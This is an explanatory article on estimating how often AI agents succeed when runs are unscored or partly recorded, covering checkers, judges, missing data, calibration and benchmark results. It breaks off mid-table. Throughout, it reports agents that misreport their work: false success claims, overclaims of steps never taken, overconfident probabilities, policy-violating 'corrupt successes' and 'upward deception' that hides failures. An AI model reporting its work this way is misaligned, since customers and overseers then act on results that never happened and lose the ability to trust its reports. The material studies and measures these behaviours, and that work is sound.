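# Estimating how often AI agents succeed when runs are unscored or only partly recorded

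## What a success rate measures and what can be missing

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and using what they return to choose its next action. An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that accomplish the task. Developers use this rate to compare models, and companies look at it before they let an agent handle bookings, payments or code.

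The success rate is simple to compute when someone has checked every attempt, but often no one has. Checking takes a purpose-built program or hours of expert time, some attempts crash halfway, and an agent that serves real customers may leave only its final message as a record. The conclusions an evaluator can draw about the rate then depend on what the rate should measure, which evidence is missing, and why it is missing.

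### The parts of a run

An airline customer asks an agent to cancel a ticket and refund the $245 fare. The task consists of the request, the airline's rules, the booking database and the tools for changing it. A run, also called a "trial", "episode" or "sample", is one attempt at the task by one agent. The transcript is the record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. If the agent ends by telling the customer that the refund has gone through, that message is its self-report. The outcome is the final state of the database, which in this run shows no refund. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction for an agent that books flights, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent said at the end.

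A checker is a program that tests this final state independently of the agent's words. For a refund task, Anthropic suggests testing that the support ticket's status is "resolved" and the refund's status is "processed". A checker can also compare the whole database with the expected one to detect side effects. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of simulated business workflows, 43.3% of the failed runs contained a change that the task did not call for. A judge is a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the run succeeded. A run is scored once a checker or a qualified person has determined its outcome.

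The refund run is a false success, because the agent reports success and the checker finds failure. If the agent had written that it could not issue the refund, the run would be an honest failure. An overclaim is a report of work that the transcript shows the agent did not do, such as an identity check. A run can contain an overclaim even when the refund arrives. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) classified the last messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their wording and could not classify 361 of them as either false successes or honest failures.

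### Which tasks, and out of how many runs

A figure such as 60% means little until the evaluator states the population of tasks, the definition of success and the denominator.

An agent's success rate depends on the task population, as an example in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the easier task makes up a quarter of the work, the success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. On a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that included each task once, the same agent's success rate would be 0.50.

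A rate for a fixed benchmark and a rate for the wider population also differ in how precisely anyone can know them. Let an evaluator draw M tasks independently from the population and make N runs of each. Write ρ for the agent's true probability of success on a task and τ² for the variance of ρ between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that the average pass rate then has the variance

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M.

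In the two-task example, τ² is 0.0675 and ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.16 for both tasks. With 100 drawn tasks and one run of each, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) is 4.8 percentage points. Ten runs of each task lower it to 2.9 points. More runs can't lower it below 2.6 points, because the uncertainty about tasks outside the sample remains. If the goal is only to estimate the average on the benchmark's own tasks, more runs bring the error towards zero. But they don't correct for a difference between the benchmark's mix of tasks and the mix that users bring.

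Some planned runs never yield a score, so a success rate also depends on which runs the denominator includes. Scoring coverage is the number of scored runs divided by the number of planned runs. In one set of experiments, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs, or 99.47%, so the choice of denominator hardly affects the success rate. The choice can have a large effect on results for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded roughly 27% of the trials from its analysis because of infrastructure faults, such as a failed login or a crash of the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works. Evaluators treat such runs differently. *SpatialBench* (2025), for example, counts a crash as a failure.

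### What the agent can do and what the user receives

If the model provider's server drops the connection in the middle of a refund, the evaluator learns nothing about the agent's ability to issue refunds, but the customer still hasn't received the money. The evaluator may have good reason to leave the run out when estimating the agent's ability, but has to count it as a failure when estimating the service customers receive.

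Repeated attempts help distinguish whether an agent can ever do a task from how often it succeeds. In the benchmark τ-bench, a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop while the agent under test answers, looks up records and changes a database. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models four times on each task. On the retail tasks, Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded in 61% of runs, which is the relevant rate for a customer who asks once. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 83% of the tasks, which is the more relevant figure for whether it can ever do them, and on all four attempts on 31%.

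An agent's work can also pass a test and still be of limited use if the test covers only part of what the user wants. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real problems from public software projects and runs each project's tests on the proposed code change. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three such projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. After METR scaled the results to that human baseline, the agents' acceptance rate still averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score. METR does not read the gap as a limit on what the agents can do, because each agent had one attempt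 and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the work after a first review.

### Errors of the checker

A scored run can carry the wrong score. τ-bench, for example, includes some requests that the agent should refuse, and it counts these tasks as successes if the database stays unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks. In the version they examined, such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A working agent built on GPT-4o did worse on the airline tasks, passing 35%. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, describes a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent that looks up the ticket, sees the restriction and refuses gets the same score as an agent that stops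 immediately without checking the ticket.

Zhu and colleagues name two conditions a benchmark should meet. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the checker means the agent completed the task.

Checkers also make mistakes in the other direction. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the complete transcripts of 496 runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, 11 of 112 verdicts (about 10%) were wrong, with eight successes counted as failures and three failures counted as successes. Correcting all 11 would raise the success rate by only 4.5 points, because the errors partly cancel. One agent in the review passed after transferring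 the customer to a human without making the two returns the customer had asked for. Another correctly gave $708 as the cost of a customer's remaining flights but failed because the checker searched its reply for "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes a run, which helps explain why evaluators seldom read everything.

Such errors can survive because developers often test a checker only on a correct demonstration. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, searched 142 simulated robot tasks for situations in which the checker conflicted with the written instruction. They found 40 defects that let incomplete work pass and 21 that rejected valid work. One checker recorded that a robot had placed a computer mouse on a stand while the robot still held it 21 cm above, because the checker tested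 for the command to open the gripper and not whether the gripper had let go. When Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same runs again, up to 9.1% of a robot controller's verdicts changed. Evaluators cannot assume that checker errors always favour the agent, since 17 of 18 defects in RoboCasa365 favoured the robot but nine of 12 in RoboDojo worked against it.

### Successes that break the rules

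Whether a run succeeded sometimes depends on how the evaluator defines success. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of a τ²-bench task. The run failed the test as written but gave the customer a better result. An agent can also reach the correct end state by forbidden means, which may be more worrying for a business. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle phone calls, notes that a snapshot of the final database cannot show whether the agent disclosed protected information or took a prohibited step along the way.

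Cao and colleagues call a run of this kind a corrupt success and measured how many of them τ-bench counts. Their stricter definition keeps the benchmark's own verdict and adds six conditions:

- the agent's actions comply with the company's policy;
- its statements about the policy are accurate;
- its claims about its own actions match its tool calls;
- the prices, dates and other data it gives match what the tools returned;
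- it respects the customer's stated wishes;
- it answers the customer's direct questions or explains why it does not.

A run that misses any of the six no longer counts as a success. GPT-5 was given the full transcript and the policy, and it judged all six.

| Model | Tasks | τ-bench success rate | With the six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 0.61 | 0.27 |
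| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The drop is large for every model, and on the retail tasks it reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral. The figures include the judge's errors. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. That review covered only runs the judge had flagged, so it does not measure how many violations the judge missed. The definition is also strict, since a misquoted rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does. An airline that has to answer for every statement its agent makes may want that strictness, but a researcher who asks whether the model can reach the right database state does not need it.

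### What evidence remains

For any one run, the evaluator's evidence is in one of five states. In the refund case they look like this:

- The run is scored. A checker has queried the database, or a qualified person has looked for the refund.
- A full transcript exists, but no score. A reader can see whether the agent called the refund tool and what the tool returned.
- Only a partial transcript exists, such as the final reply, one exchange from a longer session, or a log that breaks off before the refund call.
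- Only the self-report exists: a closing message, a status field that the agent filled in, or a probability of success that it stated.
- Nothing exists, because the run crashed early or nobody kept the record.

A run can have a full transcript and still have no score. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), 19 of the 882 runs by one version of an agent had no usable result. Results were missing mostly because a run's two graders disagreed.

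### Why outcomes are missing

The reason for a gap matters as much as its size. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data.

Outcomes are missing completely at random when their absence has nothing to do with the outcome or anything else about the run. One example is a power cut that stops whatever is running at the time. The remaining runs are a smaller but fair sample of all the runs, so their success rate is a sound estimate. Infrastructure faults like those in Terminal-Bench may fit this description, though a sandbox that crashes under heavy computation would remove demanding tasks more often than easy ones.

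Outcomes are "missing at random", a standard but confusing term, when recorded facts explain why they are missing. *Mingbird* (2026) compares several programs that turn a language model into an agent. One of them, agent-mini, lost eight runs to dropped connections, all with models of 4 or 12 billion parameters and none with the 35-billion-parameter model. Because model size is recorded, an evaluator can correct the estimate if losses among runs with the same model are unrelated to success. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 runs with a small model that succeeds 30% of the time and 100 with a large one that succeeds 70% of the time, for a true overall rate of 50%. Dropped connections remove half of the small model's runs. The remaining 150 runs contain 85 successes, or 57%. Calculating each model's success rate separately and averaging the two with equal weight brings the estimate back to 50%.

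Outcomes are missing not at random when their chance of being missing depends on the outcomes themselves, even among runs whose records look alike. Budget limits probably cause this. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of the runs received no score because they used up their budget before the agent submitted a solution. A stuck agent uses more of its budget than one that is making progress, so these runs would presumably have failed more often than the rest. Some might still have passed, since Terminal-Bench grades whatever state an agent has left when its time runs out, and 11.8% of those graded timeouts pass, according to *Benchmarks as Software*.

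An evaluator cannot determine from the records alone whether outcomes are missing at random, because that would require knowing the missing outcomes. The records may also not show that an outcome is missing. For example, the software that ran agent-mini had marked all eight of the lost runs as completed.

### A running example

An evaluator plans 1,000 runs of an airline agent, and 100 of them end without an outcome. The agent succeeds in 540 of the other 900, a true rate of 60%, but the evaluator does not know this. The evaluator sees that the agent claims success in 720 of the 900, and that a judge, given the transcripts, passes 558.

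| | True successes | True failures | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | 513 | 207 | 720 |
| Agent does not claim success | 27 | 153 | 180 |
| Judge passes the run | 486 | 72 | 558 |
| Judge fails the run | 54 | 288 | 342 |
| All runs with an outcome | 540 | 360 | 900 |

Two quantities describe how well a self-report or a judge tracks the truth. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that it marks as successes. Specificity is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. The agent's reports have a sensitivity of 513/540, or 95%, and a specificity of 153/360, or 42.5%. The judge has a sensitivity of 486/540, or 90%, and a specificity of 288/360, or 80%. If p is the true success rate, the share of runs that either of them marks as successes is

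sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

For the agent's reports, this gives 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.575 × 0.40 = 0.80, the claim rate. For the judge, it gives 0.62. This is close to the true 60% because the 72 failed runs it passed nearly offset the 54 successes it missed. If the agent succeeded only 20% of the time, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would pass 34% of the runs.

Evaluators take four main views of what to report for a set of runs like this one. Some count the agent's own reports of success, which gives 80% here. Some report the share of runs that a judge passes after reading the transcripts, here 62%. Others audit a random sample of runs, drawn with known probabilities. They determine the true outcome of each sampled run and use the errors they find to correct the estimate for the rest. Still others hold that unseen outcomes do not support a single figure,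 and that the evaluator should report the range of success rates compatible with the evidence.

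## Using the agent's own report as the outcome

An evaluator who counts a run as a success whenever the airline agent claims success reports a success rate of 80%, but the true rate is 60%.

### Why evaluators use the reports

Self-reports require nothing beyond the run itself, and nearly every run that finishes ends with one. They can also reflect evidence that a later reader lacks. When the airline agent writes its closing message, its context still contains the refund tool's output, but the company may have kept only the message.

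An agent's admission of failure is more informative than its claim of success. The airline agent does not claim success in 180 runs, and 153 of those failed. An evaluator should therefore lower the estimated probability of success from 60% to 15% when a run ends without a claim, but raise it only to 71% when the agent claims success.

Admissions of failure were even more reliable in a test with a simulated two-armed robot. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or handing them from one arm to the other. When an agent stopped, it had to report success or failure, and a hidden checker then tested the physical result. In 225 runs by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5 under two different control programs, the agents admitted failure 42 times, and the checker confirmed 40 of them.

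However, agents do not always use the evidence they have. In *RUIBench* (2026), another test of robot control, a fresh model examined only the final camera frames that the agents had already received. It recognised 70.2% of the false claims by Claude Code and 80.9% of those by Codex, two widely used agent programs. The agents had made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again.

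Runs that hit a budget limit may also have no report. When Lyu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 through Claude Code, it ran out of tool calls or time before reporting in 21 of 75 runs. It claimed success in 41 runs, which is 55% of all 75 but 76% of the 54 with a report. Only 45% of the 75 runs passed the checker. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 runs, so its reports could hardly support any estimate.

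### How the claim rate departs from the success rate

As in the running example, the claim rate q adds the successes that the agent claims to the failures that it passes off as successes:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Subtracting p gives the error that an evaluator makes by reporting q as the success rate:

q − p = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) − (1 − sensitivity) × p.

For the airline agent, this is 0.575 × 0.40 − 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.23 − 0.03. False claims add 23 percentage points to the true success rate of 60%, and unclaimed successes subtract 3, so the claim rate is 80%.

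The size of the error depends on how often the agent succeeds, even if the sensitivity and specificity of its reports stay the same. On harder tasks, where the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the claim rate is 65%. Failures reported as successes and successes reported as failures cancel out when the true success rate is 92%. Above that rate, the claim rate understates success because there are few failures to misreport.

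Unclaimed successes can also be common. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act through a simulated body and must report when they have finished. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 runs but did not end 201 of them with a report, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini-3.1-Pro reached the required state without then reporting it in only four runs. Counting only the successes that InternVL reported would miss about half of them.

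An evaluator who knows only the sensitivity can still use the claim rate to set an upper bound on the true success rate. The claims include every true success that the agent reports, so q is at least sensitivity × p, and p is at most q / sensitivity. The airline agent's true success rate is therefore at most 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84%. This bound rules out little, but it would be useful for an agent that claims success in only 30% of its runs.

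### Three shares of false claims

The airline agent makes 207 false claims. Evaluators can divide this by the number of claims, failures or runs, and the results are easy to confuse. The table gives all three for the running example and for 900 harder runs with the same sensitivity and specificity.

| False claims as a share of | True rate 60% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All claims of success | 207/720 = 28.75% | 414/585 = 70.8% |
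| All failed runs | 207/360 = 57.5% | 414/720 = 57.5% |
| All runs | 207/900 = 23% | 414/900 = 46% |

A customer who has just been told that the refund went through needs false claims as a share of all claims, which is the chance that the message is false. The share of all runs is the number of percentage points that false claims add to the claim rate. The share of failures equals 1 − specificity. It describes how the agent behaves when it fails, and it is the only one of the three that stays the same on the harder tasks in this example.

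*RUIBench* reports the claim rate alongside the shares of claims and of failures, so readers can see what an intervention changed. When the software told the agent which of its actions had failed, the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% without improving task success. An evaluator who tracked only the number of claims could have mistaken this for a decline in the agent's performance.

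### Uninformative status fields and wrong rankings

Some agents fill in a status field at the end of each run. If the field always reads "success", its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. The claim rate is then 100% whether the agent succeeds in every run or in none.

A field that varies between runs can be as uninformative as a constant one. Suppose an agent enters "success" in a random 80% of its runs. It then reports success in 80% of the runs that succeed and 80% of the runs that fail, so its claim rate is 80% whatever its true success rate. The airline agent has the same claim rate, so the evaluator cannot tell from that rate alone whether the field contains any information. *Done, But Not Sure* describes a possible real case, in which agents reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to exit, and the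 benchmark's records are not enough to tell which.

Under the formula for the claim rate, when the success rate p rises by one point, the claim rate q rises by sensitivity + specificity − 1 points. For the airline agent this factor is 0.375, so a 10-point improvement in the success rate would raise the claim rate by less than 4 points. If two agents have the same sensitivity and specificity, and the factor is above zero, their claim rates rank them correctly but understate the gap between them.

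Claim rates can rank agents in the wrong order when the agents have different reporting habits. Suppose a second airline agent succeeds in 70% of its runs, and claims success in 95% of its successful runs and 20% of its failed ones. Its claim rate is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 72.5%. The first agent succeeds in 60% of its runs but has a claim rate of 80%, so a company that compares claim rates would choose the worse agent. The claim rate overstates success by 20 points for the first agent and by 2.5 for the second. The order reverses whenever the difference between two agents' reporting errors favours the weaker agent and is larger than the difference in their success rates.

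The robot tests by Lyu and colleagues come close to such a reversal. Among runs that ended with an explicit report, GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 79%, and Claude Opus 5 in 78% or 76%, depending on the control program. Astra actually succeeded in 76% of these runs and Opus in 57% under either program, so using the reports as the outcome would have hidden nearly all of Astra's lead.

What agents report also depends on their instructions. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks in which a required tool fails in a fixed way and examined what agents told the user. Under a policy that tied claims to evidence, agents made substantially fewer reporting errors and still gave useful answers at a high rate. Two evaluators who test the same model under different reporting instructions may therefore find different rates of claimed success, even if the model succeeds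 equally often.

### Stated probabilities of success

An evaluator can ask the agent for the probability that each run succeeded, instead of a yes or no, and average the answers. This average equals the success rate only if the agent's overestimates and underestimates cancel. Whether they cancel is a separate question from whether the agent gives successful runs higher probabilities than failed ones.

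An agent's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds, so that, for example, 80% of the runs it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrated probabilities can be useless for telling runs apart. An agent is perfectly calibrated if it gives every run the same probability, equal to its average success rate.

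Researchers measure the two properties separately:

- The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts runs into groups by stated probability, takes the gap between the average probability and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of runs. Zero is perfect.
- The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

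The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both.

Three hypothetical ways of stating probabilities for the 900 airline runs, 60% of which succeed, show that how well the probabilities rank successes above failures has little to do with their average.

| Stated probabilities | Average | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every run | 60% | 0.50 | 0 |
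| 95% for each success, 85% for each failure | 91% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 100% for a random half, 20% for the other half | 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The second agent ranks every run correctly, but its average stated probability is 31 points above its success rate. The third agent's average is correct, even though neither of the probabilities it states matches how often those runs succeed. In general, the average differs from the success rate by at most the ECE, and by exactly the ECE when the stated probabilities are too high in every group.

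### How far stated probabilities are off

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of such estimates. Three models attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding changes to software projects. A separate instance of the same model, which could read files but not see test results, then estimated the probability of success.

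Before the run, this estimator had only the task description and the code. During the run, it received the agent's work up to 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the run, it examined the proposed code change. A further version was prompted to look for bugs before giving a probability.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before the run | Estimate after the run | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
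| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average in the table is far too high. Seeing the finished work did not help the estimators tell successes from failures either. For GPT, the AUROC was 0.62 before the run and 0.58 after it, and it also fell for the other two models. With 100 tasks, these differences are within the margin of error, but there is no evidence for any of the three models that the later estimate is better. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the estimator. In one case where the change failed, the estimate was 45% beforehand, because the task required the exact name of a browser setting, and rose to 82% once the estimator saw the code.

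The estimates made during the run fell as work progressed. Claude's average fell from 58% at a quarter of the steps to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, while the actual success rate was 27%. An evaluator who asked between the last two points might have got the right average by luck. Confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so the decline was of little use for identifying which runs were going wrong.

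The prompt to find bugs reduced overconfidence but more than doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52. It lowered GPT's estimates about equally for successes and failures, which didn't help distinguish between them. It lowered Claude's and Gemini's estimates more for failures than for successes, but neither difference was statistically significant. Before the run, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

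These results do not test the argument that an agent knows more about its own run, because the estimator was not the agent that did the work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) comes closer, since it collected each agent's confidence alongside its tool calls on long tasks. The agents' average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while 31% of the runs succeeded. The ECE equaled the gap between average confidence and success rate both times (0.46, then 0.34), so almost all of the error must have been overconfidence.

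Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5.1 with three prompting methods on five benchmarks, using 100 tasks for each combination. The agent's stated confidence was too high throughout, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. Its average confidence would therefore overstate its success rate by roughly 24 to 66 percentage points. Part of the gap may arise because the agent rated its confidence in its latest action, not in the whole task.

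Matsnev's results also show that a method can rank runs well and still be poorly calibrated. In a simulated online shop, one method reached an AUROC of 0.90 with an ECE of 0.45. Its scores could help a company decide which orders to inspect first, but averaging them would give an estimated success rate of about 71% when the actual rate was 26%.

### Combining confidence from several steps

Some agents state a confidence at every step, but multiplying these figures can give the wrong probability for the whole run because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed or fail together, and never if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. The confidence stated at each step can be accurate in both cases.

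A combined confidence score can also look informative when the length of the run would predict the outcome just as well. Matsnev took the geometric mean of the confidences in each run, a form of the product adjusted for the number of steps, and obtained AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 on simulated household tasks. He then discarded the confidences and used one divided by the number of steps, which gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, so length alone identified most of them. Lin and colleagues also found, in experiments with four models, that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

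### Confidence in data analysis

Many analyses have no checker, so it is especially tempting to rely on the agent's stated confidence. For *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer yes-or-no research questions from 11 datasets, with 100 runs on each. They then repeated the runs with the data shuffled to destroy any real relationships. A supervising agent read each analysis and predicted how often repeating it with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer.

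The predictions had a rank correlation with the actual frequencies of 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rewolinski and colleagues call the reported confidence "nearly uninformative". They tested whether conclusions were stable, and a stable conclusion can still be wrong. But if an agent cannot predict whether it would reach the same answer again, an evaluator has little reason to trust its stated probability of being right.

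### What would make self-reports usable

Subtracting a standard amount for overconfidence will not fix these estimates. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning questions and found overconfidence on hard tests but substantial underconfidence on easy ones. Those were not agent runs, but *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tool-using agents' bias also varies, and that web search and similar tools make them overconfident. A correction based on one mix of tasks may therefore be too large for another, or may lower an estimate that should be raised.

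Self-reports are usable when the evaluator knows the error rates of this agent on these tasks, under the same reporting instructions. With a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 42.5% and a claim rate of 80%, the claim-rate formula gives the true success rate of 60%. If the evaluator instead used a specificity of 60% from another agent, the formula would give 73%. The evaluator can learn these error rates only from scored runs, ideally a random sample of the runs in question.

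Stated probabilities have the same requirement. Kaddour and colleagues used known outcomes to fit a curve that converts GPT's stated probabilities into more realistic ones, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The conversion could not improve how well the probabilities ranked successes above failures, which was poor to begin with (AUROC 0.58). Calibrated probabilities that barely separate successes from failures must be close to the overall success rate, here 35%, for most runs. Nearly all the information in the corrected average therefore came from the scored runs, not from the model's stated probabilities.

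## How far claimed success exceeds actual success

In the running example, false claims raise the airline agent's claimed success rate 23 percentage points above its actual rate. In tests of real agents, the gap ranges from less than half a point to more than 50 points. It depends on how often an agent fails and how often it presents those failures as successes. Many published percentages cover only the second factor.

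### Customer service

The largest set of scored runs comes from τ²-bench. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analyzed 9,876 runs by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard, of which the checker had marked 1,730 as failures. It searched the last message of each failed run for phrases that indicate a claim of success, such as "all set", and phrases that indicate an honest failure, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". The search found 616 false successes, whose last messages contained only success phrases, and 753 honest failures, whose last messages contained only failure phrases. The other 361 messages contained both kinds or neither.

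| Domain | Runs | Success rate | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 78% | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 78% | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 89% | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 82% | 36% | 6.2% |

The agents succeeded in 82.5% of the runs. They falsely claimed success in another 6.2%, more than a third of the failures, or in 9.9% if every unclear message was also a false claim. If they also claimed every real success, an evaluator who counted claims would report a success rate between 88.7% and 92.4%.

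The combined figure pools domains that differ greatly. Telecom accounts for 41% of the runs but only 15 of the 616 false successes. In airline and retail together, false successes add about 10 points to the success rate, or about 15 if the unclear messages were also false claims.

The share of failures that are false successes varies just as much between models: 13% for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If a model fails in a fifth of its runs, counting false successes as successes would raise its success rate by 2.6 percentage points at a 13% share and by 15.8 at a 79% share.

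The wording of a message doesn't always show what the agent claimed. A human reader checked 200 of the classified runs and agreed with 92 of the 100 labeled false successes and 91 of the 100 labeled honest failures. However, "honest failure" is a broad category that includes runs where the agent's last message asks "shall I proceed?" and admits no failure.

Errors by the benchmark's checker may matter more. In the expert review by Vaghasiya and colleagues, eight of 112 retail verdicts on τ²-bench (7%) marked a successful run as a failure. An agent that has issued a refund will normally say so, so if the checker wrongly fails the run, it looks like a false success. If the checker wrongly failed 7% of the retail runs in this larger set, those errors would account for about a third of the retail failures. The two sets contain different runs, so the error rate may not apply to the larger set,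 but the 47% could be well above the true share.

### Personal apps

AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Agents can end a run by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so no one has to interpret a closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that the agent claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs with an informative status (1,425 of 1,879).

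That percentage excludes most of the data. The analysis dropped two of the four agent programs because the only status they ever recorded was "success", and it dropped every run without a status. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are much less capable than the agents of 2026.

The two remaining programs made 3,510 runs, of which 2,014 ended with "success", 454 with "fail" and 1,042 with no status. Of the success reports, 1,425 were false and 589 were true. All of the runs marked "fail" had failed. Among runs with a status, the agents claimed success in 82% and achieved it in 24%, a gap of 58 points. Across all 3,510 runs, they claimed success in 57% and, if every run without a status failed, achieved it in 17%.

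AppWorld agents falsely claimed success in a larger share of their failures than the τ²-bench agents did, and they also failed much more often. If they had succeeded as often as the τ²-bench agents but still claimed success in 75.8% of failures, false claims would have added only about 13 points to their claimed success rate.

### Robots

*RUIBench* shows a large gap between claimed and actual success for models current in late 2026. Its 30 simulated tasks include setting a table, solving the Tower of Hanoi and inserting a graphics card. Each run ends when the agent declares the task complete, gives up or reaches a limit, and the agent never sees the checker's result. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) each attempted every task once with each of 13 ways of controlling the robot.

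| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| False claims among all claims | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that end in a claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Actual success rate implied by these figures | 70.0% | 71.8% |

The agents claimed success in almost every run that succeeded, so nearly all of the gap between claimed and actual success comes from false claims. The gap is 24.6 points for Claude Code and 20.0 for Codex, close to the 23 points in the running example.

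The share of failed runs that end in a claim of success can mislead, as a comparison of three control methods shows. Claude Code made 90 runs with each method. It issued one action at a time, issued a sequence of actions without checking the scene in between, or wrote a small program that responded to the scene.

| Control method | Success rate | False claims among failures | False claims among all runs |
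|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 57.8% | 27 of 38 (71%) | 30% |
| Sequence of actions | 65.6% | 24 of 31 (77%) | 27% |
| Program | 75.6% | 19 of 22 (86%) | 21% |

With programs, the agent declared the task complete in a larger share of its failed runs. But it failed less often, so the gap between claimed and actual success shrank.

A fresh model recognised most of both agents' false claims from camera frames the agents had already received. For Codex, the fresh model was the same underlying model as the agent, so an inability to interpret the images can't explain most of Codex's errors. The test covered only false claims, so it does not show how often the fresh model would reject a genuine success.

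Some agents' messages included evidence against their own claims of success. In one run, Codex had to set up dominoes that would topple onto a bell. It declared the task complete but mentioned that one domino had fallen. The judge pointed out that the fallen domino left a gap in the chain. An evaluator who recorded only the claim of completion would miss the mention of the fallen domino.

### Tasks that cannot succeed

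Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They call it "upward deception" when an agent hides its failure from the user it works for. They define this by comparing the agent's final report with what happened during the run, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

No agent could complete these tasks as requested. The true success rate p is therefore zero, so the claim rate equals 1 − specificity and depends only on how agents report their failures. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted an agent as honest if it disclosed the problem or the real source of its answer.

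| Obstacle | Runs without disclosure, average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
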